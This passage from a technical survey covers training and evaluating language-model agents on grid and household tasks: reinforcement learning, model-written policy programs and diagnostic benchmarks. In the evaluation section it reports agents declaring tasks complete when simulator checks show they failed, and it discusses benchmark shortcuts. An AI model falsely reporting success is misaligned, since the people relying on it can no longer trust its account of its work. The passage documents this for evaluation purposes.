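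GRPO, a common algorithm for this, replaces the value head with a comparison between attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, using eight attempts per task. The models received a reward only for finishing the task in ALFWorld, but were also rewarded for partial progress in BabyAI.

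| Model | BabyAI before | BabyAI after | ALFWorld before | ALFWorld after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 61.8 | 86.6 | 13.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 67.0 | 88.8 | 26.6 | 92.0 |

The smaller model performed almost as well as the larger one after training, so training mattered more than size here. Training on easy tasks before hard ones also helped a little. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it gave a BabyAI score of 89.3, compared with 86.6 for mixing them.

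Even smaller models now do well on ALFWorld. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports success rates of 90.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 96.1% for one with 7 billion, which is 17 to 19 points above plain GRPO in the same setup. That puts plain GRPO at about 78% for the larger model, whereas Xi and colleagues reached 92.0% with GRPO and a model of the same size. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, because the setup can matter as much as the algorithm. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) added an exploration reward to PPO and reached 94.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

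### From text to images: RoboAgent

ALFWorld is much harder when the model gets images, as a robot would, instead of text. GPT-4o completes about 80% of the tasks from text and 24% from images. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, on household tasks of this kind.

The same network plays several roles with different prompts. As a scheduler, it writes a short passage that restates the task, lists what it has finished and names the next step. It then calls on one of five narrower abilities: suggesting where to look for an object, finding the object in the picture, describing its state, turning an instruction into actions, and summing up what happened. Training had three stages:

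1. **Imitation.** The model learned from 640,000 examples based on expert plans. The simulator knows where everything is, so a program could also write the right answers for the five abilities.
2. **Correction.** The model attempted the training tasks itself, and the program wrote the right answers for the situations it got into. This technique is known as DAgger.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The scheduler earned a reward of 1 whenever an ability it called on completed a step of handling an object. An expert program computed each call's advantage exactly, because it could work out the best continuation from any situation.

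| Success after | ALFWorld with images | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| + correction | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| + reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 67.0% |

EB-ALFRED uses similar tasks with more varied instructions. Xu and colleagues give no score on it for the 3-billion-parameter model before training, but a related 72-billion-parameter model scored 39.7% without training, and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. Most of the improvement after imitation came from correction, at least on ALFWorld, where the agent has to search the room. Reinforcement learning added 4.5 and 2.7 points, but it needed new material to help. When Xu and colleagues ran this last stage only on the expert plans, the ALFWorld score fell to 71.6%.

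### What each kind of training requires

| Training | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of good actions | Reward, running environment |
| Imitation with correction | A running environment, and an expert that can judge any situation the learner reaches | Reward |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Records of good and bad actions with their rewards | Running environment |
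| Online reinforcement learning | A reward, and an environment that the agent can restart and try many thousands of times | Expert, records |

Imitation is the easiest method to arrange, but it prepares the agent only for situations in the expert's records, and one wrong turn may take it outside them. Carta and colleagues compared GLAM with imitation on the task of going to an object, using 400,000 steps for each method. GLAM reached a success rate of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for a model that imitated a program with perfect success and 0.69 for one that imitated the GLAM agent. The experiment had only two runs per method, and the imitators trained on their data for only one pass, so the 0.09 gap is suggestive at best. RoboAgent's rise from 44.8% to 73.1% is stronger evidence that an imitator needs practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

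Offline reinforcement learning can learn from failures as well as successes, but it cannot try actions missing from the recorded data, so it has to guess their value. RoboAgent's last stage also uses prepared situations instead of a running simulator. It avoids guessing only because the expert program can calculate the value of any choice, which nobody can do for a real kitchen.

Online training avoids both problems but needs a great deal of experience. GLAM needed 250,000 steps to reach a success rate of 0.8 on simple grid tasks. A single robot taking ten seconds per step would need 29 days nonstop to take that many, and someone would have to reset the room after every attempt. This explains why nearly all the work described here takes place in simulators, and why SayCan's parts were trained separately.

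### How training collapses

A language model's success can rise for a while during reinforcement learning and then fall. *RAGEN* (2025) found this with both PPO and GRPO in simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model's reasoning was varied early in training but later became repetitive. PPO's value function delayed the instability but did not prevent the decline in reasoning.

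Researchers often watch for this with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a kind of collapse that entropy misses. If X is the input and Z the written reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The usual monitors measure H(Z|X), the variety among answers to the same input. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A model in DoorKey could write ten differently worded passages about looking for the key, and write the same ten when it already holds the key, so H(Z|X) would be high and I(X;Z) close to zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

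They test for this collapse by taking a passage of reasoning and finding which input in the batch makes it most probable. If the reasoning depends on the input, this often picks out the right one. After complete collapse, the test does no better than chance, which is 1.6% with 64 inputs. In their experiments, the test's accuracy fell well before the success rate did, so it can serve as an early warning. Across training runs, its correlation with success was moderate at best (+0.39), while entropy's was slightly negative.

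If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The training objective also contains terms that keep the output varied and close to the original model, and these keep changing the weights in the same way regardless of the input. When most tasks are too hard or too easy, these terms dominate the weight updates.

The remedy is to skip tasks whose attempts all earned about the same reward. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery ice. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model behind RoboAgent, gained 12 points on Sokoban from images and went from 19.5% to 79.0% on FrozenLake. The gains were smaller with other algorithms, and with GRPO the success rate on FrozenLake fell by 3 points.

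Wang and colleagues also count shrinking reasoning as a symptom, since it got shorter in all eight environments they examined. But length alone is a poor warning sign. When Xi and colleagues trained their smaller model on easy BabyAI tasks, its output fell from 625 tokens per episode to 161, while its success rate rose to 87.3%. Much of the drop in output came from needing 4 turns instead of 11, and the text per turn shrank by about a third.

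### Forgetting, and skills that stay behind

Training a model in a second environment seems to make it forget little of what it learned in the first. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, an online shopping game, and then on a crafting game, its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Longer sequences of environments caused more forgetting, mainly in ALFWorld and a question-answering task. Training also does little harm to general language ability. After TWOSOME's training, LLaMA-7B scored the same or slightly better on three standard language tests, and fell from 0.33 to 0.32 or 0.30 on the fourth, depending on the task it had trained on.

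But the skills seldom carry over to an environment the model hasn't trained in. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training on one environment raised scores on the others by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Sometimes scores fell, as when training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's reliance on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every turn and WebShop doesn't.

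Transfer works better when the simulator stays the same. Tan and colleagues' agent, trained to heat a pancake in VirtualHome, also completed the television task 97% of the time, while the untrained model could hardly do it. Without further training, RoboAgent succeeded on 94.0% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms in the text version of ALFWorld. In EB-Habitat, a household benchmark built on a different simulator, it scored 22.3%, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o without any further training.

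Even a high score in the training environment may mean less than it appears to. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that in ALFWorld the list of allowed actions is enough for a perfect policy, without the observations. For example, the command to take an apple from the fridge is listed only if there is an apple in the fridge. The criticism applies to agents that receive this list, which Xi and colleagues' ALFWorld agents did not. A builder can test for the shortcut by replacing the observations with meaningless codes. When Yao and colleagues did this in 2021 with an earlier text-game agent that was given the valid actions, it played just as well.

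## Having the language model write the agent's program

GLAM's language model has to run six times for every step the agent takes, and it needed hundreds of thousands of training steps before it played well. A language model can instead do its work once, in advance, by writing a program that plays the game. The policy is then ordinary code, and the method doesn't train a network for the task or change the language model's weights.

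The model seldom writes a correct program on the first try. A coding agent therefore writes a first version, runs it in the environment, reads the log and revises the code. It repeats this until the program is good enough or the budget runs out.

### What such a program does in DoorKey

The following made-up sketch would solve DoorKey. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid, so the program has to keep its own map.

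```
stored between steps: map, position, facing, has_key, door_open

at each step:
    copy every visible tile into map

    if not has_key:         target, final = key,  "pick up"
    else if not door_open:  target, final = door, "toggle"
    else:                   target, final = goal, "forward"

    if target is not in map:
        target = nearest unseen tile beside a known floor tile

    route = shortest route over known floor to a tile beside target

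    if route is not empty:         action = first move of route
    else if not facing target:     action = turn towards target
    else:                          action = final

    update position, facing, has_key and door_open
    return action
```

The line about unseen tiles makes the agent explore. If the key isn't on the map, the agent walks to the edge of the known area to see what lies beyond. Breadth-first search can find the route by checking every situation that is one move away, then two moves, and so on. The search should count turns as moves, because each turn uses a step.

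A plan in words contains the same three subgoals, but it needs a separate controller, and it doesn't specify how to tell when a subgoal is finished or what to do if the key is out of sight. The program handles all of this in code and decides what to do at every step, so it works for every layout without another call to the language model. If the model leaves out the first condition, the program would repeat the faulty plan's mistake of going to the door without the key. The first test run would show the agent stuck there, and the model could correct the code.

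### From single commands to whole policies

*Code as Policies* (2022) applied the idea to robots. A person gives a command, and a language model trained on code writes a short program to carry it out. The program calls an object detector to find things and ready-made movement functions to act. The prompt contains several example commands, each followed by a suitable program. If the new program uses a function that doesn't exist yet, the model writes that function too.

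Later work tried to produce one program that handles all versions of a task, and used testing to improve it. Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal (2025), in *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models*, had six models write programs for DoorKey and two other MiniGrid tasks, with the whole grid visible. They ran each program on a set of training layouts, gave the model the three worst results and asked for a better version, repeating this until the average score stopped rising.

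On DoorKey, OpenAI's o1 wrote a program that solved every layout at the first attempt, while GPT-4o never produced one that worked. Revision raised o3-mini from 80% to 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73% to 92% and Claude 3.7 from 78% to 91%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1 from 94% to 85%. The drop may come from the procedure as printed, which returns the last program even though that program, by definition, didn't improve on the one before. It would be safer to return the best version.

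Revising the program for DoorKey cost about $0.08, while having o3-mini plan each layout from scratch cost about $0.003 per layout, so the program pays for itself after about 28 layouts. However, DoorKey is easy to program, though hard to learn by trial and error, and a simple hand-written program did as well as the best model-written one, with an average reward of 0.98.

### PromptPO

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, compared model-written programs with reinforcement learning on 19 tasks. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a description of the observations, the actions and the reward in Python, but not the rules by which actions change the environment. The model first writes a function that summarises an episode in a few statistics. Then each round has three steps:

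1. The model writes ten candidate programs.
2. The researchers' code runs them all and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The model compares that program with earlier ones in three or four sentences, which go into the prompt for the next round.

PromptPO matched or beat the best learning algorithm on 15 of the 19 tasks and used less than a tenth of the experience on 11. It lost on four tasks with robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the program has to set the torque on every joint. It did well on four robot-arm tasks in which the program only chooses how far to move the hand.

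Five of the tasks were random 10×10 grids, created so that the model could not know them from its training. The prompt didn't explain the tile types, which could block the agent, hold it in place, send it back to the start or end the game. PromptPO solved three of these grids. In the other two, the goal gave a reward only after the agent had stepped on two special tiles in order. Neither PromptPO nor the learning algorithms discovered this, so the two grids were ties and are counted among the 15 successes. When the researchers described the two tiles in the prompt, the model wrote a program that visited them.

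This task has the same structure as DoorKey but uses numbered tiles instead of named objects. Without the words "key" and "door" to suggest the order of steps, the model has to find it by trial and error, and ten programs per round weren't enough.

### GPT-6 Astra against learning algorithms

The largest test so far is the November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the DQN and DreamerV3 results on DoorKey given earlier. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. They gave Codex a description of each task, the environment's source code and a tool for test runs, and told it not to train a model or load trained weights. Codex could play up to 1,600 episodes per task, and it submitted the version of its program that scored best in a 100-episode test. The researchers repeated everything three times.

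There were 16 online tasks, in which the agent could try out its programs. Four came from MiniGrid, four were battles from the video game StarCraft II, four had several simple agents cooperate, and four involved landing a spacecraft or walking on two legs. The programs beat model-free learners, which learn directly from experience, on 15 of the 16. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85.3% of the time and the learner 94.8%. Model-based learners, which also learn to predict the environment, did better than the programs in that battle, in one cooperation task and in both walking tasks.

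In MiniGrid the programs succeeded in 100% of episodes on all four games. The table shows how many environment steps each method took to reach 80%.

| Game | GPT-6 Astra's program | DQN | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 1,789 | never | 400,000 |
| FourRooms | 3,651 | never | 3,100,000 |
| Dynamic Obstacles 8×8 | 1,643 | 533,333 | 3,500,000 (one run of three) |
| Memory | 1,221 | never | never |

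The step count for the programs includes the 100-episode test. In DoorKey, 1,789 steps over 100 episodes is 17.9 per episode, about the length of the direct route, so the first program must have worked almost at once. One of the cooperation tasks has episodes of exactly 25 steps, and its count is exactly 2,500. In such cases the steps went to testing a program, and the coding agent learned almost nothing from them.

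Revision mattered more in the walking tasks. One early program let the walker's body get ahead of its supporting foot, and the walker fell. After examining the failures, the agent lowered a speed threshold in two rules from 0.29 to 0.22. The walker then switched legs earlier and stayed upright until the time limit. The agent still needed about 530,000 steps of testing to match PPO, compared with PPO's 633,000.

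For BabyAI, the coding agent could not run the game, but it had the source code and 2,000 expert demonstrations for each of six tasks. Its programs succeeded 99.3% of the time on average. Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the record of earlier ones, was the best of six learning algorithms trained on the same demonstrations, at 65.3%. When the researchers withheld the demonstrations, the programs succeeded 100% of the time. On the BabyAI task that involves unlocking a door among distracting objects, the programs always succeeded, whereas GLAM's agent never learned to unlock doors reliably.

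### Where the programs did badly

Zhang and colleagues also tested programs on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot and maze data. The coding agent could read the source code and fit simple statistical models to the data, but it could not train a neural network or run the environment. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets roughly 100.

| Tasks | Program | Best learner's average |
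|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen chores with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping (MuJoCo) | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Controlling a many-jointed hand (Adroit) | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The programs did worse than the learners on the two groups of tasks that require the finest control. The gap was widest where the recordings came from mixed, often poor behaviour. On one such hopping task, the programs averaged 25.5, compared with 95.0 for the best learner.

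One walking program shows how this can go wrong. The agent chose the version that best copied the recorded actions from stretches where the robot did well. The copy was accurate on the recordings, but the finished program scored 3.7, and in at least 67 of 100 episodes the robot ended up behind its starting point. As with imitation learning, small errors took the robot into situations that the recordings didn't cover, and the agent had no way to notice this without test runs.

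A program can also depend on details of its environment that a person would hardly consider part of the task. When the researchers changed the view in MiniGrid from 7×7 tiles to 5×5, or to the whole grid, success fell from 100% to between 0% and 11% on all four games. This happened mostly because the program receives the view as a list of numbers, and when the view changes, it reads each tile from the wrong place in the list. Most trained networks could not accept the new list at all.

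The model repaired this in one revision by reading the old program, the source code and a description of the new view, then rewriting the program without running it. The success rate returned to 98.7–100%. A similar revision worked in Dynamic Obstacles, where the original program's success rate had dropped to 15–19% once the starting positions became random.

The StarCraft programs were harder to repair. With a shorter sight range, the marine program's win rate fell from 85.3% to 4.0%, and the model's revision lowered it to 1.7%. A learner trained at that range won 95.3% of its games. With a longer sight range, the original program's win rate rose to 97.7% but the revised program's was only 71.3%, so a model can easily make a working program worse by rewriting it without testing it.

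### How much came from the source code

Reading the source code could give the coding agent a decisive advantage, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without it. The agent had only the task description, the documentation of observations and actions, and its own test runs.

| Tasks | With source code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (four games) | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft battles (average) | 96.2% | 91.5% |
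| Landing, with wind | 277.6 | 280.8 |
| Walking | 295.6 | 236.0 |
| Walking, hard terrain | −13.4 | −28.2 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 96.2 | 40.9 |

The source code wasn't necessary in MiniGrid and only made the programs a little more efficient. In FourRooms, for instance, the code specifies that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so a program that has found the opening can treat the rest of the wall as solid. Programs written with this knowledge took 28.4 actions on average, compared with 34.4 for the others. Programs written without the source code mapped what they had seen and searched at the edge of the unseen area, as in the DoorKey sketch.

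Walking got worse on average, but the three runs without source code varied so much (a standard deviation of 79 points) that the difference could be due to chance. These scores also come from the same tests used to choose which version the agent submitted, so they are slightly too high in both conditions.

Access to the source code made the clearest difference in the kitchen with partial demonstrations, where the programs finished all four chores in 92% of episodes with it and 3% without. The recorded rewards show that some chore got done but not which one. The source code contains the test for each chore, so the agent could work out which recorded actions moved the kettle, for example, and copy them. Source code therefore helps most when the agent can't experiment and the data are hard to interpret.

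### Familiar games and weak opponents

GPT-6 Astra's perfect MiniGrid scores without source code don't prove that it worked out the rules by itself. MiniGrid's code and documentation are public, so the model may have learned the rules from them during training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that Gemini 3 Pro, with no internet access, reproduced from memory the map in a standard maze's documentation, so they drew a new map.

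Recall of training data can't explain all of these results. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for cooperative games without source code or internet access. The programs had to play with partners written in separate runs. One game was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare orders together. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of its six layouts or describe what made them difficult, but its programs scored between 137 and 211 with these partners, depending on the layout, while the best trained networks scored between 6 and 112. The programs also did well on two layouts the researchers designed.

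The random-grid results in PromptPO also support this, within limits. The model could write a good search for a grid it had never seen, but it missed a rule that it could neither read nor guess. General knowledge of how to program a search seems to transfer well to new tasks, but the model has to get a particular game's rules from training, the source code, the prompt or test runs.

Some of the baselines were also weak. DQN received only the current view, so it could not remember a key it had just walked past. Zhang and colleagues gave it a potential-based shaping reward for approaching the key, the door and the goal in turn, but it still succeeded in only 11.7% of DoorKey episodes. Other learners do far better on the same game, including the small policy of Monteiro and colleagues and the PPO agent that Wang and colleagues trained with revised model-written rewards. On the hard walking task,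 PPO averaged −96, about what a walker gets for falling over almost immediately, so beating it there means little.

The count of environment steps also excludes the language model's work. At OpenAI's standard prices, the programs cost an average of $0.91 per MiniGrid game, $13.93 per landing or walking task and $17.13 per StarCraft battle. That is cheap compared with a robot's or a programmer's time. But a MiniGrid simulator runs so fast that 400,000 steps also cost very little, so using 200 times fewer steps does not cut the total cost 200-fold. Saving steps matters more when each step is slow, expensive or risky, but source code is often unavailable for those environments.

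### Is training for each task still necessary?

Zhang and colleagues ask this question in their title and answer that training need not be the default. They say some complex control tasks may still need reinforcement learning, and they suggest that a program could serve as a starting point for further training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill are more direct in the blog version of their paper, where they recommend that practitioners try a method like PromptPO first.

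Both comparisons are uneven, as Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge. The learner starts from random weights, while the language model has already learned from much of what people have written about mazes, robots and programming. The results are therefore weak evidence about which is the better learning method. But the comparison is fair for someone who just needs a working agent, since they can use either.

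The evidence supports trying a program first when three conditions hold. The rules must be available to read or easy to discover by testing. The observations must be symbolic, such as a grid of object codes or a list of positions, because writing rules by hand for raw camera images is very hard. The actions must not require fine control. DoorKey meets all three conditions, whereas a kitchen robot would need other components to meet any of them.

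Robotics researchers often supply an object detector for the images and a movement library for the arm, much as in *Code as Policies*. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists several recent systems in which a general coding agent controls a robot through the robot's programming interface. One is a controller written with Claude Fable that pushes a T-shaped block into place without demonstrations. The paper also notes that success depends on how abstract the interface is. PromptPO's results fit this pattern, as they were poor with joint torques and good with hand movements.

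Program writing can also be combined with training, as Chirra and colleagues did in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Good play depends on remembering a long history of hints, which is hard to write as rules. The best programs scored about 22 of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, and trained networks scored about 24.5. But the networks develop private conventions, and they scored between 4 and 6 when paired with a bot that follows a convention popular among human players.

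The programs scored between 18 and 20 with this bot, because the coding agent could read a description of the convention and turn it into code. The researchers then trained a new network on the objective

loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

where the first part rewards high scores with copies of itself, and the second is small when the network gives a high probability to the action that the program would choose. The network learned to use the history of hints without drifting away from the convention. It scored 24.3 with copies of itself and about 22 with the bot, more than the bot scores with its own copy (21.05).

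Some coding agents now run the training themselves. In HARBOR, one of the systems in *Embodied First Exam*, a team of agents sets up simulated environments, designs the rewards and tunes the reinforcement learning. Two others, Agent as Policy and ENPIRE, let the coding agent choose between approaches and so decide whether a task needs training.

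## Testing the agent and counting its cost

A useful test shows why an agent fails and whether a simpler agent would have done as well. An agent that fails at DoorKey may have misread the picture, tried to open the door without the key, or made a good plan and then turned the wrong way. A builder can't tell from the success rate which of these to fix.

### Test seeing, rules and planning separately

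Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, did this for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their benchmark, GridProbe, presents every board both as an image and as a grid of text symbols with the same content. The difference in a model's score is its visual cost:

visual cost = accuracy from text − accuracy from the image

Four small tests cover the abilities needed to solve a level. The model names the object in a marked cell, gives the row and column of a marked cell, predicts the result of a single move, and tracks the player's position over 5 to 20 moves. In the main task, the model must solve 225 newly generated levels with one to three boxes. In the interactive version, it plays up to three moves at a time and receives the new board.

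The table shows accuracy from images, then from text.

| Model | Finding row and column | Predicting one move | Levels solved interactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87.1% / 84.0% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7% / 99.2% | 99.4% / 98.2% | 81.3% / 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3% / 83.3% | 50.0% / 81.0% | 5.8% / 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6% / 81.2% | 28.7% / 28.7% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
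| Random answers or moves | under 3% | 20% | 0.5% |

The two Qwen models both solve very few levels from images, but for different reasons. The 32-billion-parameter model can't predict a single move even from text, so reading images better would not be enough to help it. The 8-billion-parameter model applies the rules well from text but miscounts rows and columns in pictures. When the researchers printed row and column numbers along the border, its interactive success rate rose from 5.8% to 18.7%. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash can read the board and apply the rules, so their failures come from planning. Of their 140 failed interactive attempts, 131 ended in a deadlock, where a push has made the level unsolvable.

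Zhang, Tan and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by training the models. They trained only the vision part of the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model on 20,000 board-reading questions, and its interactive success rose to 20.4% without any practice at solving levels. After training on the same questions, a sister model that fails at the rules could find cells perfectly but still solved almost no levels. Training the Thinking model on 8,000 solved levels didn't help, and its success from text input fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

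A hard task can also hide a perception problem. Visual input lowered the Thinking model's score by 7.6 points when it had to write a whole Sokoban solution at once, but by 37.7 points in an interactive maze, where planning is easier. A builder should therefore include some easy levels in the tests.

The same split works for DoorKey. The builder can ask the model where the key is and what "toggle" does to a locked door when the agent isn't holding the key, and then ask for a plan. The builder can test execution alone by giving the controller a correct plan written by hand, and planning alone by having a person or a perfect script carry out the model's plan.

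If such tests aren't practical, reading the logs gives a rougher answer. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of language-model agents on ten MiniGrid tasks. A third came from unfamiliarity with the game's rules, and 29% from agents misreading their own history.

### Compare with a random agent, a small trained agent and a script

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, April 2026) tested nine language models on three text maps of 19×21 cells. Each move revealed the 5×5 block of cells around the agent. In one task, the model had 400 moves to uncover as much of the map as possible. In the other, it had to reach a goal whose position it knew. Each model had 13 runs per map and could not write code.

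Random moves uncovered 53.7% of the easy map, 45.8% of the medium one and 35.6% of the hard one. Without examples in the prompt, six of the nine models uncovered less than that on the first two maps, and five did so on the third. Many of them tended to go up or right and got stuck in a corner, sometimes for more than 100 steps. A model that uncovered 44% of the easy map would look moderately capable without the random agent to compare against.

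GPT-5 reached the goal in every run, taking 26, 48 and 32 steps on the three maps, where the shortest routes were 26, 25 and 24. This comparison is strict because finding the shortest route requires a full view of the map. A fairer baseline would be a script that has only the agent's view and walks to the nearest unexplored edge, as the DoorKey program does.

The third comparison is with a small network trained on the task itself. It shows whether the language model adds anything beyond ordinary learning. In Monteiro and colleagues' DoorKey test, for example, the small trained policy beat both frozen language models.

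### Change names, looks and layouts

A model may do well on a popular benchmark because it has memorised it or because its default behaviour happens to suit it, so tests should at least use new layouts. These should also differ in structure, because results on one map can mislead. In the April study, GPT-5-mini reached the goal in every run on the easy and hard maps but in none on the medium map, which has shallow recesses that look like ways through.

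Changing the names in a task tests whether the agent understands its structure or only its vocabulary. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems when the names were random. Changing how a board is drawn similarly tests whether the agent's vision depends on the drawing style. GPT-6.1 found 97.5% of marked cells in GridProbe's standard mazes, but only 43.3% when the boards had flat colours and no grid lines. Adding row and column numbers raised this to 88.8%.

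A subtler change is to move objects to unusual places. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The game normally chooses each object's starting place from a list of allowed places with equal probability. The researchers made some places much more likely than others, and the agents did worse even though the tasks and the allowed places stayed the same.

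Their remedy was a belief, a list of the places where an unseen object could be, with a probability for each. With four possible cupboards, the changed rule would give probabilities of about 54%, 23%, 14% and 10%. If the first cupboard is empty, the program sets its probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 46%, which gives 49%, 30% and 21%. The agent can query the program for the object's likely locations before choosing where to look. If it searches from the most to the least likely cupboard, it opens 1.8 cupboards on average, compared with 2.5 if all four are equally likely.

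Access to the belief largely restored performance after the change, and it helped all three models in the study. With the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, it helped more than a plain memory of what the agent had already seen. But Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief program by hand from the game's own rules. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. The agent with the belief found it because the program included the game's rules, which allow eggs in the bin but not on shelves or in drawers. Part of the gain therefore comes from information that an agent would not have in a real kitchen.

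Agents trained with reinforcement learning also need testing with the exact prompt format they will use. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a courier in a simulated city, scored by profit per hour. It earned 5.80 with the plain prompt, but 4.03 when they added a reasoning method and a memory after training. A model trained with regular summaries of its own history earned 7.07 with the same additions.

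### Check what the agent declares

An agent should stop when a task is done and say so when a task is impossible, and the builder should check both decisions against the state of the world. The builder can easily make a task impossible, for example by leaving the key out of DoorKey or putting it behind the locked door. The agent should search everything it can reach before it gives up. The builder should also count how often the agent gives up on solvable tasks, since an agent that always declares a task impossible would score perfectly on the impossible ones. The models in the October 2026 test of planning claims had the opposite problem and seldom recognised an impossible task.

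False success, where an agent reports completing a task it has failed, is just as common a problem. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that read images and text on their Embodied Agent Arena, which combines tasks from many household and robot benchmarks. In one task, a simulated person had to sit on a couch. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both issued the command to sit, declared the task complete and stopped, but the simulator's check found that the person wasn't sitting.

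In another task, DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but the goal was to put it in the bathtub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked the soap up and corrected it. All of these commands ran without errors, so a test that checked only whether commands run would have missed the mistake.

### Look for damage that appears later

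Some plans run to the end but cause harm that appears only afterwards. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulate a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects and track hidden conditions such as contamination. If a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe. They call this a latent failure. An immediate failure blocks an action on the spot, as when the robot tries to chop without a knife.

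Six models planned 100 cooking tasks, which need 26.6 actions on average. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Between 29% and 56% had at least one latent failure, and many of these failures could not be undone. The strongest of the six, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were from early 2026, so current models may do better.

The researchers also compared ways of using GPT-5.4:

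| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ReAct: act, observe, decide again | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predict each action's effects while writing the plan | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback after every step removed nearly all immediate failures but increased latent ones. A dirty board triggers no error message, and an agent that keeps going after an error takes more actions, each of which can cause new harm. Asking the model to predict each action's consequences and check for hazards worked much better. Tests of household agents should therefore check the final state for side effects, such as a stove left on, as well as whether the agent reached the goal.

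### Report the spread

If an agent succeeds in a share p of n independent episodes, the standard error of that share is

√( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

A success rate of 80% measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Showing reliably that one agent is 5 points better than another at this level takes about 1,000 episodes for each. Fewer are usually enough if both agents play the same layouts and the builder compares their results layout by layout.

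Small tests can produce strange rankings. Chen and colleagues ran each MiniGrid task with one seed, the number that fixes the random layout. When three copies of a model debated every move, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 solved six of the ten tasks, the 9-billion-parameter version solved one and the 27-billion-parameter version solved five. The smallest model is probably not the best player. With GPT-5-mini, debating solved six tasks and answering directly solved three, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors. A firmer result is that all 18 set-ups with GPT-5-mini failed the same three tasks, including the maze FourRooms.

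GPT-5 succeeded in all 13 of its runs on one map, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. Repeated runs on one map also don't measure how much results vary between maps.

The mix of tasks can also change which model scores higher. In the Arena's robot-arm tasks, with one run per task, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 44.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Huang, Zhao and colleagues gave each of the 13 source benchmarks equal weight, the order reversed, with 44.5% for Opus and 47.4% for Gemini. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the builder also needs to repeat the training with several seeds, because test episodes only measure the variation of one finished agent.

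### Which gaps have closed

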